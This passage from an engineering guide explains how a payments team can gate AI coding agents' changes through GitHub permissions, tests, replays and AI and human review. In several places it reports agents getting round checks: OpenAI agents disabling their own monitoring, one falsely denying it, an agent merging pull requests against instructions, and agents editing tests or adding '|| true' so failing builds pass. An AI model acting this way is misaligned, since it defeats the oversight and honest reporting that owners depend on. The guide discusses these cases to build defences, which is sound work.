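The merge queue can also introduce faults. GitHub found that the April 2026 fault, which undid earlier merges, affected only squash merges (which combine a pull request's commits into one) in groups of more than one pull request. A payments team can avoid this fault by limiting each group to one pull request, though merging will be somewhat slower.

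### Branches in between

Agents often split a large task into a stack, a chain of pull requests where the first merges into main and each later one merges into the branch of the one before. If branch protection covers only main, an agent can merge the later ones without restriction, even after new commits have outdated their approvals. Manji reports an agent doing this.

A company can reasonably leave these branches unprotected if a code owner reads the full combined diff before it enters main and doesn't rely on approvals of the parts. It could instead use a ruleset that matches the intermediate branches by name and applies the same approvals and checks there, but this requires more approvals, and somebody still has to consider whether the parts work together. For a small payments repository, one review of the final combined change is probably a better use of people's time. A stack too large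 to read that way should go into main as several separate changes.

### Files that define the gate

Some of the rules are in GitHub's settings, which the agent can't reach without administrator rights. Others are in ordinary files that it could change in a pull request. Each of these needs a human owner:

- Build and test workflows, and the scripts they call. On an ordinary pull request, GitHub runs the workflow as that pull request has edited it, so an agent's change to the tests can affect the result of its own check.
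- The tests for money code. Deleting one line that checks the expected fee can turn a failure into a pass.
- The owners file. GitHub reads the version on the branch that will receive the change, so an agent can't remove an owner and benefit in the same pull request. The next pull request would benefit, though.
- Approval policies, such as a file listing the kinds of change that may merge with fewer approvals or with none.
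- The agent's instruction files and the settings for its external tools. An edit to these can change how the agent behaves in every later task. GitHub recommends code owners for such files.

A stricter option is a push rule that rejects any push that changes files in the listed paths. The agent's edit then never reaches a pull request. People who maintain those files need permission to bypass the rule, so this suits files that seldom change.

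### Why written instructions are not enough

A permission is more reliable than writing "never merge" in the agent's instruction file, because GitHub blocks the merge however the model interprets its task. With only the instruction, the agent will probably comply most of the time. But the model interprets that instruction alongside other text, and a task description or an error message may seem to justify an exception.

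In October 2026, OpenAI reported two incidents in which its AI agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and one then falsely told its user that it hadn't removed the monitoring. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, but said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

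These two incidents show that an agent can weaken a safeguard while carrying out an ordinary task. If a payments team tells an agent to "get the build passing", the agent might similarly decide that a failing payout test is in the way. Both incidents happened inside one company and involved monitoring systems, so they don't show how often an agent would try to get around a merge gate. Manji reports that at Bashi AI, an agent with explicit instructions to research and take no action merged two pull requests.

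Instructions are still useful, because an agent told not to edit the tax tables will waste less of its own time and the reviewers'. But the company shouldn't count instructions as a control.

### A sample set-up for a small payments repository

In this owners file, all three teams contain only people. It belongs in the `.github` folder.

```
# Default: any engineer
*                        @example/engineers

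# Money code, including settings, jobs and tests
/payouts/                @example/payments
/tax/                    @example/payments
/jobs/                   @example/payments
/migrations/             @example/payments
/config/                 @example/payments
/tests/money/            @example/payments
/requirements.txt        @example/payments

# Files that define the gate: keep these last
/.github/                @example/gate-owners
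/ci/                     @example/gate-owners
/policy/                 @example/gate-owners
AGENTS.md                @example/gate-owners
CLAUDE.md                @example/gate-owners
.mcp.json                @example/gate-owners
```

The first line gives every new folder an owner. The last three entries have no leading slash, so they match agent instructions and tool settings anywhere in the repository. The main hazard is the order of the entries. If someone later adds `*.md @example/writers` at the bottom, the writers become the owners of the agent's instructions. A line for `*.yml` could similarly remove the payments team as owner of the exchange-rate settings.

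The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* for its software projects require most of the settings below but make code-owner review optional. It should be compulsory for code that handles money, because it is the setting that stops an agent's approval from counting.

| Setting | Value for the payments repository |
|---|---|
| Agent's account | Its own; can write code and open pull requests |
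| Administrator rights, deployment keys | None for the agent |
| Workflows on the agent's changes | Wait for a person to start them |
| Protected branches | Main and all release branches |
| Bypass for administrators | Off |
| Bypass and exempt lists | Empty, except for the people allowed to merge, in a separate ruleset |
| Who may merge | A team of people |
| Auto-merge | Off |
| Force pushes and deletions | Blocked |
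| Required approvals | One code owner; two from the payments team for `/payouts/` |
| Stale approvals | Dismissed when the diff changes |
| Last push | Approved by someone other than its pusher |
| Dismissing reviews | Named people only |
| Required checks | Named, with one accepted source |
| Combined result | Merge queue, or branches up to date before merging |

### Testing the gate with a harmless change

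A pull request that adds a comment to a file in `/payouts/` can test most of these settings, since a comment has no effect on any payment. The team should pause automatic deployment first, in case the gate fails and the change merges. GitHub should refuse the push or merge in each of the first six steps:

1. From the agent's account, push the comment straight to main. The error message should contain the code GH006 under branch protection, or GH013 under a ruleset.
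2. Open the pull request from the agent's account and approve it from an account that isn't a code owner, ideally another agent's. If the agent is Copilot, the person who requested the change should approve too. Try to merge.
3. Collect the required approvals, then push a second comment from the agent's account. The approvals should lapse.
4. Have a code owner push a third comment and approve it. The merge should stay blocked until somebody else approves that push.
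5. Add a test that always fails, get the change approved, and use the agent's account to report the required check as passed.
6. Remove the failing test and, before anyone approves again, try to merge as an administrator.
7. Collect the approvals and let the checks pass. Try to merge from the agent's account, and to add the pull request to the queue if there is one. GitHub should refuse. Then have an authorised person merge it.

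The person's merge at the end should succeed. If it doesn't, the earlier refusals may have come from a broken check that blocks everything, and the test has to start again. The team should repeat the test whenever someone changes the settings, and also every month or so, because one new entry on an exempt list can make the other restrictions ineffective.

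## What automated tests and AI reviewers can catch before a person looks

Requiring payout tests to pass before a merge helps only if the tests would fail on a wrong payout. Moonwell's tests checked only that each price was above zero, so an incorrect price of $1.12 passed. Code that handles money needs tests that check exact rules on thousands of amounts, and tests that compare the new code's results with payments the company has already made. An AI reviewer can then look for faults that no test covers.

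### Rules that must always hold

An ordinary test checks one example, such as a 15-cent fee on a $10 payout. An invariant is a rule that should hold for every payment. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, gives the example "account balance can never become negative." Once an invariant is written as code, a library such as Hypothesis (for Python) generates thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks it. Osmani recommends this for agents' work because the generated inputs don't depend on the assumptions of the agent that wrote the code.

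For payments, the most useful rules are:

- Debits equal credits. When a seller withdraws $10.50 and the fee is 16 cents, $10.50 leaves the seller's balance, $10.34 goes to the bank and 16 cents goes to the company's fee account. The test generates payouts, refunds and failed transfers, and adds up the entries after each one.
- No payment happens twice. The test sends the same request twice with the same idempotency key and checks that the money moved once. It should also simulate a timeout in which the bank makes the payment but its reply never arrives, because the code will then try again.
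- No balance passes its limit. Testing one payment at a time isn't enough. If an account may pay out $1,000 a day and two $600 payments start at the same moment, each may find that nothing has gone out yet, and both succeed.

Code can satisfy all of these rules and still charge the wrong fee. If it takes 15 cents from the $10.50 payout, the seller receives $10.35 and the entries balance. A narrower rule, that the fee should never differ from the exact 1.5% by more than half a cent, would catch this. Even that rule would miss the fault on the $3.00 payout, because 4 and 5 cents are both half a cent from the exact fee of 4.5 cents.

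### Replaying past payments

Suppose the company has corrected its rounding so that exact halves go up, and later asks an agent to simplify the fee code. The agent writes:

```
fee = payout_cents * 15 // 1000
```

In Python, `//` divides and drops the fraction, so this line rounds every fee down. Tests using payouts of $10, $20 and $50 would all pass, because the fees are exactly 15, 30 and 75 cents. But when payout amounts are evenly spread, about half the fees have a fraction of half a cent or more, and each of those is now a cent too low. The company loses an average of about half a cent per payout, or $5,000 over a million payouts.

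The company exposes the fault by running the old and new code on the same past payouts and comparing the fees to the cent. Osmani calls this a differential test and suggests using random inputs or a sample of production traffic.

| Payout | Exact fee (cents) | Old code | New code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 15.00 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| $10.20 | 15.30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| $10.50 | 15.75 | 16 | 15 | −1 |
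| $3.00 | 4.50 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| $6.10 | 9.15 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| $27.80 | 41.70 | 42 | 41 | −1 |

The replay would show about 500,000 differences in a million payouts, each of one cent in the seller's favour. The agent was only supposed to simplify the code, so even one difference is a reason to stop.

A replay is harder to read when the change is meant to alter amounts, as the original rounding fix was. Osmani advises keeping a list of approved differences. When the company switched from rounding fees up to rounding them to the nearest cent, a fee could correctly fall by one cent if its fraction was below half a cent, and all other fees should have stayed the same. The fee on the $3.00 payout broke that rule by falling from 5 cents to 4 when its fraction was exactly half a cent, so the replay would have caught the fault that both of the agent's tests missed. A person who knows the contract should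 write the list, because an agent working from its own code could approve its own mistake.

The replay has to use a stand-in for the bank so that it sends no money. It also needs the exchange rates, tax tables and feature flags that applied on the day of each payment, or false differences will hide the real ones. A list of amounts and differences is enough for the agent to fix a fault, so it doesn't need customers' records.

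Replaying past data would probably have exposed the faults behind two of the losses described earlier. Running a day's prices through Moonwell's old and new settings would have shown the price of cbETH collapsing, and calculating existing Compound users' rewards under the new code would have turned up some enormous ones. Replay covers only situations that have already occurred, so a new currency has to be tested with generated inputs. Neither method would have caught Knight's fault, which was a server that never received the new code.

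### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

An agent that writes tests for its own fee code may work out the expected results from that code. If Python's default rounding turns a 4.5-cent fee on a $3.00 payout into 4 cents, the agent may write a test that expects 4 cents. The test will pass until somebody corrects the code.

Several studies from July 2026 found this problem in tests written by language models. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026), tests that models generated after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of tests they generated independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when models worked from faulty code, an average of 2.98% of their tests failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites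 Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a function compared two pieces of text incorrectly, and the model treated the result as the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. None of this work was on payment systems, so the percentages may not carry over, but a model that hasn't seen the seller contract has even less information about what the code should do.

Taking a test's expected results from a plain-language description of what the code should do helps somewhat. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that this improved fault detection, but people still had to check the expected results. Before the agent starts on the fee code, the payments team could work out about 20 fees by hand from the contract, including several exact halves. The agent can add any number of tests, but the owners file should require the payments team's approval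 for any edit to those 20.

### How an AI review works

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, built its own AI review system. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes what happens when an engineer opens a merge request:

1. A program removes files that it considers noise, such as copies of outside libraries and the lock files that record their exact versions. It keeps database changes even when a tool generated them.
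2. The program sorts the change by size and file path. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets one general reviewer, while a change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches security-sensitive files, gets all the specialists.
3. Up to seven AI reviewers work in parallel on subjects such as security, performance and code quality. Each can search the rest of the code, and its instructions list what to ignore as well as what to report.
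4. Another model, the coordinator, merges duplicate findings and drops speculative ones. If it is unsure about a finding, it reads the source code to check.
5. The coordinator posts one comment with the findings ranked as critical, warning or suggestion. A critical finding blocks the merge.

For code that handles money, a company should include lock files in what the reviewers see, because without them the reviewers can't tell that a change installs a different version of the library that does the arithmetic. It should also add the path of any file that sets a fee rate to the sensitive list. Changing a rate from 0.015 to 0.15 is a one-line edit, so it would otherwise get the lightest review.

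Anthropic sells a similar service. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a verification step checks the suspected problems against the code's behavior. The service removes duplicates, ranks the rest and comments on the relevant lines. It never approves or blocks a pull request, whereas Cloudflare's coordinator can do both. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. Cloudflare's reviews cost $1.19 on average and took a median of 3 minutes 39 seconds.

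The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has added AI review stages to its own process, which Wang (2026) describes in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Before a pull request exists, an agent with no memory of the earlier work reviews the diff. After the pull request opens, other agents look for bugs, and several verifiers vote on each finding. Voting reduces false alarms, but it can also discard a correct finding that most of the verifiers fail to understand.

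#### How sure a reviewer should be before commenting

Cloudflare's system averaged 1.2 findings per review, which the company kept low on purpose. OpenAI made the same choice for the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted that it would miss somewhat more faults so that developers would trust the comments it did make. They express the value of a comment roughly like this:

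value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of being correct, checking it costs $25 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm does another $20 of harm by reducing trust. If the finding concerns the $5,000 rounding loss, reporting it is worth $500 − $25 − $18 = $457. If it concerns a $50 fault on a help page, reporting it is worth $5 − $25 − $18 = −$38. A threshold that suits most of a company's code will therefore hide findings in its payout code that are worth checking. Anthropic's service lets a team change what the service reports by adding an instruction file to the repository, so a payments team could ask for every finding that might affect an amount, even a doubtful one.

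### How many faults AI reviewers find

Companies mostly publish figures about the comments their AI reviewers make. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, and that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case, the service flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a system's login checks, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed. AI review can therefore catch small, serious faults, but these figures don't measure how many it misses, because they cover only the comments it makes.

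Wang reports a more useful measure, the share of merged pull requests that the team had to undo. For Claude Code, that share fell by more than 40% from June to September 2026, while the number of merged pull requests more than doubled. AI review was only one of several safeguards, so it may not account for the whole drop. The measure also leaves out faulty changes that the team didn't notice.

#### Tests on known bugs

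Measuring how many bugs AI reviewers miss requires code changes with known bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later found, either during review or after the merge. The AI reviewers received the change and the rest of the code without being told that there was a bug. Yang and colleagues checked whether the known bug was among each reviewer's five most serious findings.

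The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs for about $3 per review. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7%. Newer models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher. However, Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those that had escaped the original review, which are the ones a company most needs help with.

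On 800 further tasks from one large company's private code, performance was up to 25.5% lower. One reason is that only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, against 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowing the project, checking other files or running the program. Bugs in payment code often can't be seen in the diff either, because the contract that sets the fee isn't there.

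Yang and colleagues also found that agents did worse on large changes and on pull requests meant to fix a bug. After allowing for other differences, agents' odds of finding a bug in such a fix were about half as high as in a pull request that added a feature. The researchers suggest that an agent checking whether a fix works may look less closely at what else it breaks. Agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Running code made up 8% of their steps, so a replay done by the test system gives them information that they seldom gather themselves.

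Other tests give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best systems found about a third of the known defects in 174 pull requests from Python projects. Most of the gap probably comes from simpler review methods and from models older or smaller than Opus 5. The judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects, so a team that judged it by the quality of its comments would have greatly overestimated how many defects it catches.

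*Code Review Agent Benchmark* and *SWE-PRBench*, both from March 2026, measured how often AI reviewers raised the same issues as people. The agents in the first raised about 40% of the issues that people had raised, and no model in the second raised more than 31%. Those results are now old, and the scores don't count real bugs that an AI reviewer found and people missed.

#### What happens to pull requests that only bots review

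*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) compared 281 pull requests that had comments only from review bots with 1,176 that had comments only from people, all in public repositories with AI-generated code. Projects merged 45.20% of the bot-only group and closed 34.88% without merging, compared with 68.37% and 21.60% of the human-only group. Of the 98 bot-only pull requests closed without merging, 60.2% had mostly noisy comments, meaning that at most 30% of the comments contained keywords for serious problems such as crashes, security flaws or poor performance.

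Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that people should stay involved, but their data only weakly support this, because a reviewer that stops bad changes also lowers the merge rate. Maintainers may also have ignored the pull requests they didn't want, leaving the bots as the only commenters. A comment pointing out that the code rounds a fee down might contain none of the keywords. The "review agent" category is also broad, since the bot with the most pull requests among the 98 was GitHub's security scanner.

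Faults that an AI reviewer finds still have to be fixed correctly. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a system in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third acted on the comments. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but the average score on a set of programming tasks didn't change significantly. When an agent responds to a review by editing code that handles money, the tests and the replay should run again.

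### When the same model writes and reviews

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who writes as paddo (2026) argues that reviews by one model share its blind spots, however many copies take part. The developer went through five weeks of logs and found 51 reviews in which another company's model examined a change after Claude had reviewed it. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One of these bugs made the software count a refund twice after a request to Stripe timed out. Codex and Grok, a model from xAI, each found it separately.

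The log shows that Claude's review can miss a serious payment fault that other models find, but not how often this happens. The 51 reviews covered far fewer than 51 independent changes. The serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Developers or agents added commits after Claude's review, and some of the bugs may have come from those. Claude was working at medium effort. It also judged which of the other models' findings were correct, and rejected about a quarter of them.

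The log also lacks a comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Yang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, in which one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 49.0% of the bugs that had escaped human review. Combining three reviews by that model raised this to 53.6%, while combining reviews from three different models raised it to 52.8%. The pattern was the same for bugs that people had caught before the merge. In this test, the gain came from repeating the review, and using different models added nothing further.

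*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that when the same model reviewed code twice, both reviews raised 52.2% of all the findings. Repeating a review can therefore produce many new findings, but some mistakes persist across runs. When paddo replayed real changes, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs on one change, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed every time. On another change, every model failed.

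OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 46% of the AI reviewer's comments on pull requests written by Codex, compared with 53% on those written by people. They take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on its own model's work. The evidence is indirect because these percentages don't include faults that the model misses in both writing and review.

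A second review of code that handles money is worth having, and it might as well come from a different model, since that cost about the same as repeating the first review in Yang and colleagues' test. The team shouldn't treat the two reviews as independent, though, because both models may share a wrong assumption. A replay is better protection against that because it compares amounts rather than relying on a model's judgement.

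### The argument that agents should replace human reviewers

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, thinks companies should stop requiring people to read most changes. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), he argues that agents can now serve all the purposes of review more cheaply, including finding defects, enforcing standards and spreading knowledge through a team. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working time on reviews, and a pull request often waits more than a day for one.

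Monperrus also argues that human review of agents' code gives false comfort. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines with a subtle error in them. The tests pass, a thorough reading would take too long, and the reviewer approves. As agents write more, the review queue grows and people read less carefully. He proposes having an independent agent review the code and call in a person only when that agent is uncertain or the change is high-risk.

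Monperrus's warning about hurried approvals is persuasive, given how quickly agents' pull requests have multiplied. But it is at least as good a reason to send human reviewers fewer, better-prepared changes as it is to remove those reviewers. His evidence for relying on agents is weaker. He reports no new experiment and relies partly on a benchmark that counts a repair as successful if it passes the project's tests, which the faulty rounding code would also pass. He describes agents' reviews as "instantaneous, deterministic, and auditable", but Anthropic's take 20 minutes on average, and two reviews by the same model can differ in about half of their findings.

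Monperrus accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of security flaw it tends to write. He proposes having models that specialise in security check for them, but these are unlikely to catch a wrongly rounded fee. For faults that an AI reviewer misses more generally, his main remedy is to run several independent agents, possibly built on different models, and require them to agree before sign-off. This helps when at least one agent detects the problem. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do, so requiring agreement would not have caught the fault. Text inside a change can mislead an AI reviewer, whether or not its author intended it to.

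Missing business context is a harder problem for his proposal. Whether the fee on a $3.00 payout should be 4 or 5 cents depends on what the company agreed with its sellers, and more agents won't reveal that agreement if it isn't in the repository or the task. The company can write the rule down, and an agent that reads "round exact halves up" has a good chance of noticing that Python rounds them differently by default. But someone first has to realise that the rule matters. Cloudflare describes a related gap in its own system, which can flag a change to the format two programs use to communicate but can't confirm that everyone relying on that format has updated their code.

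Monperrus makes exceptions, keeping human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person has to take legal responsibility. He also keeps a role for people where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. Most code that sets fees or sends payouts meets at least one of those conditions. He and a cautious payments team would therefore disagree mainly about the code around it, such as the wording of a help page or the layout of a seller's dashboard.

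## Reading the full diff of a change to money code

Tests and AI reviewers can miss faults that depend on the seller contract or on how the bank behaves when something goes wrong. An engineer who knows both can find such faults by reading the full diff slowly. Many reviewers don't seem to read agents' changes this way, and those who do can get through only a few a day.

### A reading order

GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, so a reviewer who starts at the top gives the most attention to whatever happens to come first. GitHub's own guide to agents' pull requests recommends starting with the file list and the build scripts. The steps below adapt that order to money code:

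1. Write down the intended effect before opening the diff. One sentence is enough, but it should come from the original task, not from the agent's description. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) lists anchoring and confirmation bias among the things that weaken reviews, and a reviewer who starts with a fluent description may just look for code that matches it.
2. Compare the list of changed files with that sentence. A change to the way payouts retry has no reason to touch the tax tables. Look for missing files too. If the format of payout records changes but the reconciliation report doesn't, the report may misread every new record.
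3. Open every file that GitHub has collapsed. It hides generated files and very large diffs until the reviewer clicks on them, and a lock file or a long fee table can fall into either group. Make sure "Hide whitespace" is off as well. In Python, indentation decides which lines belong to a condition, so moving a line four spaces to the left can apply a fee to everyone.
4. Read configuration and database changes before the code. They are usually short, and they can alter the effect of everything else. A shorter time limit on bank requests, for example, makes retries more common. Check the build scripts at this point too, because an agent can get failing tests through by adding `|| true` to the command that runs them, which makes it report success regardless.
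5. Trace each amount from where it enters the system to the ledger. GitHub's guide suggests following the most important path. In money code, every path that carries an amount deserves this, including refunds and failed payments. It helps to use a real number and write down its unit at each step: 1,050 cents in, 16 to the fee account, 1,034 to the bank.
6. Along the way, check units, currency, sign, rounding, retries, concurrency (what happens when two things run at once) and permissions.
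7. Read the changed and deleted tests, including any that the agent has renamed or marked as skipped. For a bug fix, GitHub's guide asks for a new test that fails on the old code. If the agent can't write one, the fix is incomplete or the agent has misunderstood the bug.
8. Test one claim against something outside the diff. Work out a fee by hand from the contract, look up the bank's rules, or search the repository for a function that already does the same job.

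The faults to look for while tracing an amount can be hard to see in a diff:

| Check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Units | A setting holds the fee as 1.5, meaning per cent, but the code expects 0.015 |
| Currency | The code adds a €50 refund to a dollar balance as 50 |
| Sign | The code subtracts a refund already stored as −$20, so a $100 bill becomes $120 |
| Rounding | Three equal instalments of $100 come to $33.33 each, and a cent disappears |
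| Retries | A second request carries a new label, so the bank treats it as a new payment |
| Concurrency | Two payout jobs pick up the same unpaid record before either marks it as paid |
| Permissions | A refund page checks that the user has logged in, but not that the order is theirs |

The outside check can be slow. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) describes reviewers moving between issue trackers, requirements databases, team chats and documentation to find what they need. But reviewers can't see some faults without it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five functions, and each bug was an error only under the conventions of a particular trade. One function split an insurance premium using a fixed 365-day year where the convention was to count the actual days. AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much of the convention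 could be inferred from the code. The sample was tiny and the test didn't include people, but a person who hasn't seen the convention has no more information than a model does.

Searching for existing code is worthwhile because agents often write a new function where an old one would do. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared each new function with the most similar one already in the project, across 617 pull requests to a single Python project. On a scale where a higher score means closer duplication, agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153. In a payments system, a second copy of the fee formula is risky because someone who corrects one copy may not know about the other.

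Reviewers sometimes catch problems that the diff alone doesn't show. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, since the method missed many such references.

### A retry that pays people twice

Suppose the bank sometimes takes too long to answer a payout request. The company's code gives up, marks the payout as failed and leaves it for staff to look into the next morning. The company asks an agent to make these payouts retry automatically, and the agent submits this:

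```diff
 def send_payout(payout):
-    return bank.transfer(payout.account, payout.amount_cents)
+    for attempt in range(3):
+        try:
+            return bank.transfer(payout.account,
+                                 payout.amount_cents)
+        except Timeout:
+            if attempt == 2:
+                raise
```

The new code tries up to three times and reports a failure only if the third attempt also times out. The agent includes a test in which a stand-in for the bank times out once and then accepts the payment. The test passes on the new code and fails on the old code, in line with GitHub's guide. A replay of past payouts shows no differences because its stand-in for the bank always responds.

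A reviewer who began by writing "late payouts go through without staff, and each seller gets the money once" needs to know what the bank did with the first request, and this code doesn't show that. A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have made the payment and been slow to confirm it. If the bank had already paid, the loop pays the seller again.

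With 200,000 payouts a day, 0.1% timing out and the bank having already paid half of those, the company pays about 100 people twice each day. If the average payout is $400, the daily loss is:

200,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $400 = $40,000

A daily reconciliation would probably expose this the next morning, since the bank statement would show more payments than the ledger. If the company reconciled only once a month, the total could reach $1.2 million, and the company would then have to ask about 3,000 sellers to return the money.

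The old code was clumsy, but staff looked up each late payout before sending it again. The diff removes that check without deleting any line that mentions it, so a reviewer will notice only if they know how the company handles failed payouts.

The repair is an idempotency key that stays the same for every attempt, so that the bank can recognise a repeat:

```diff
 def send_payout(payout):
+    key = f"payout-{payout.id}"
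     for attempt in range(3):
         try:
             return bank.transfer(payout.account,
-                                 payout.amount_cents)
+                                 payout.amount_cents,
+                                 idempotency_key=key)
```

If the agent had generated a random key inside the loop, the diff would look much the same, but the bank would treat each attempt as a new payment. The reviewer also needs to check the bank's documentation, because a key prevents duplicate payments only while the bank stores it. If the bank deletes keys after 24 hours and a job resends Friday's failed payouts on Monday, some sellers will still get paid twice. In that case, the code should check the earlier payment's status with the bank before sending another.

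### When to ask for a smaller change

This example is nine lines long, but agents can produce hundreds of lines at a time. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites studies suggesting that reviewers should read no more than 200 lines an hour.

GitHub's guide advises asking for a smaller pull request in any of four situations:

- The diff touches more than five unrelated files.
- The reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence.
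- The agent has given no plan, or has left the description empty.
- The checks are failing and the diff changes only test files.

Another reason to refuse a large change to money code is that the reviewer can't trace every amount in one sitting. At 200 lines an hour, a 600-line change takes three hours to read, and few people are still reading carefully by the end. A payments team could reasonably set its limit at about 200 lines, excluding generated files. The guide suggests asking for a breakdown before writing any comments, because agents often abandon large, unplanned pull requests or respond to reviews without addressing the point.

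A good split separates changes that shouldn't affect any payment, such as renaming and moving code, from those that should. The first kind is easy to check because a replay should show no differences. Each part also has to be safe to deploy on its own. Putting the retry in one pull request and the idempotency key in the next would be a mistake, since the company might deploy the retry before anyone approves the key.

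Splitting a change also adds review time. *DeputyDev* (2025) notes that every pull request carries some fixed overhead, mostly from switching context. If writing down the intended effect and checking the contract take 20 minutes per pull request, a 600-line change that takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to review whole takes 5 hours in six parts. Very small pieces can also make it harder to see how the parts fit together. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) treats both fragmented and very large pull requests as warning signs for missed bugs and advises against a universal ideal size, so the 200-line limit is only a starting point.

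### How people review agents' changes in practice

Studies of public GitHub projects give very different figures for how many agents' pull requests go unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agents' pull requests in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from AI agents, and 16% showed some human involvement. These figures probably understate how much people read, because the researchers counted an approval with no comment as no review.

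*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked only at merged pull requests and followed them for longer. The share of agents' changes that merged with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as the share for people's changes.

However, the reviewer was often the person who had requested the change. Nobody else examined the code in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% of people's. Agarwal and colleagues note that agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the requester counts as a reviewer, but less if the requester counts as the author. For money code, it is safer to count the requester as the author, as GitHub's approval rule for Copilot does.

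A person can be involved in a pull request without evaluating the code. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found human involvement in about 30% of each group. But a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on people's. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged pull requests by hand and found that 79.1% had merged with no visible revision in response to a reviewer, though some of those changes may have been correct. When reviewers got involved, they commonly dealt with missing tests, build settings or project conventions rather than the code's main function.

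#### Why reviewers might read less closely

Agarwal and colleagues devote most of their study to what practitioners write about code review. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, sampled 3,100 that discussed code review, and used a language model to label the claims in them. From these labels they built a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

Practitioners commonly say that reviews become shallow because reviewers with too much to read start to skim, and because polished code makes them less careful. Treating an agent's code with deliberate suspicion helps, but it makes each review slower. The researchers present all this as a theory to test, and their sample over-represents enthusiastic early users and companies with something to sell.

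In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than those written by people. But they described much the same range of checks for both, so their distrust may not lead to more checking.

Reviewers may also read less carefully as they get used to agents' pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. Approval of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Agents improved during 2025, which could justify some of the extra approvals,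 and the study didn't measure code quality directly. The results still give a payments team a reason to rotate reviewers and to have someone else reread a change after one person has given a long run of approvals.

Counting or scanning reviewers' comments may not be enough to spot the problem. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found that approvals rose with experience, but simple measures of the comments' language didn't reveal the change.

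Huang and colleagues provide weaker evidence of complacency. They used a model to classify the emotions in review comments, and found that comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry or disgusted. According to GitHub's guide, this means reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, but people may just be less inclined to get angry at a bot. The study didn't measure approvals or whether reviewers had noticed the duplicated functions.

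### Permission prompts and diffs

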